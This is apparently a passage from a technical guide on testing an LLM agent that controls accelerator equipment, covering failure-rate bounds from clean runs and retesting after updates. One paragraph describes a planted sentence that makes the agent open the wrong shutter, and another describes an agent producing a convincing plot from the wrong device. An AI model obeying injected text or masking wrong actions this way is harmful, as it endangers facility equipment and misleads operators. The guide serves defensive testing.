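For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound, which is 3/300, or 1%, after 300 clean runs. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would still see 300 clean runs about one time in 20. A facility that ran 20 scripts a week at that rate would have a serious mistake about every five weeks.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
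|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which is possible only on a simulator. Even 300 sweeps of one insertion device would take at least 30 hours of waiting and measuring on the ring. The 30 supervised runs in stage 4 are meant to expose differences between the simulator and the real machine, and are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

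The runs also have to be independent. Ten repetitions of 30 requests give 300 runs, but if the agent always misreads the same phrase, the repetitions add almost no information. In the worst case, the tester has 30 independent results and a bound of 10%. Cai and colleagues allowed for this by averaging the five attempts at each task and basing their error estimates on the 37 tasks.

Clean runs, however many there are, don't show that the agent is safe against hostile input. The calculation assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for one that doesn't. If a planted sentence makes the agent open the wrong shutter every time, 300 ordinary requests will not reveal it. Finding such weaknesses takes people who try to defeat the system, as the ARTIQ team did with its safety filter.

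If the model changes, the count restarts, because the 300 runs tested the old model. The count includes only mistakes the tester can detect. If the agent uses the wrong device but produces a convincing plot, the run counts as clean unless someone compares the agent's writes with the request.

### Retesting after an update

Agents change more often than most control-room software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents a model consults change over time. The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

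| Change | Tests to repeat | Stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, or documents the agent reads | The sampled tests, with a new count | Stage 2, then a shorter stage 3 |
| Image | The exact tests, and replays of saved runs | Stage 2 until they pass |
| Tools, hooks, approval settings or Osprey version | Everything | Stage 1 |
| Channel list, gateway rules or limits | Refused channels, out-of-range values, and requests that need a channel name | Stage 4 for any newly writable channel |
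| Host kernel or container software | Resource limits, file access and outside connections | None if they pass |
| Motor controller or other equipment | Out-of-range values, lost connection and operator stop, on the real device | Stage 4 for that device |

Adding a channel to the index can affect requests for other channels. For example, if the index gains a second beam-size monitor, a request for "beam size" may lead the agent to the wrong monitor. The list of typical requests should therefore include some for channels that closely resemble others in the index.

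A model can also change without anyone at the facility updating it. Du and colleagues discuss agent programs that switch to a local model when the preferred one is unreachable, and say that the switch should be visible to users or require their approval. Each fallback model needs its own sampled tests, and the execution service should give untested ones read-only access.

Security updates can't wait for a month in shadow mode. Staff can install a kernel update in the morning, run the exact tests in seconds or minutes, and return the system to service the same day. It is harder to replace a model that its provider retires at short notice. The facility can test the successor in shadow mode while the old model is still available. If the old model disappears first, staff should turn off the agent's write access and run sweeps from reviewed scripts until the new model has passed testing.
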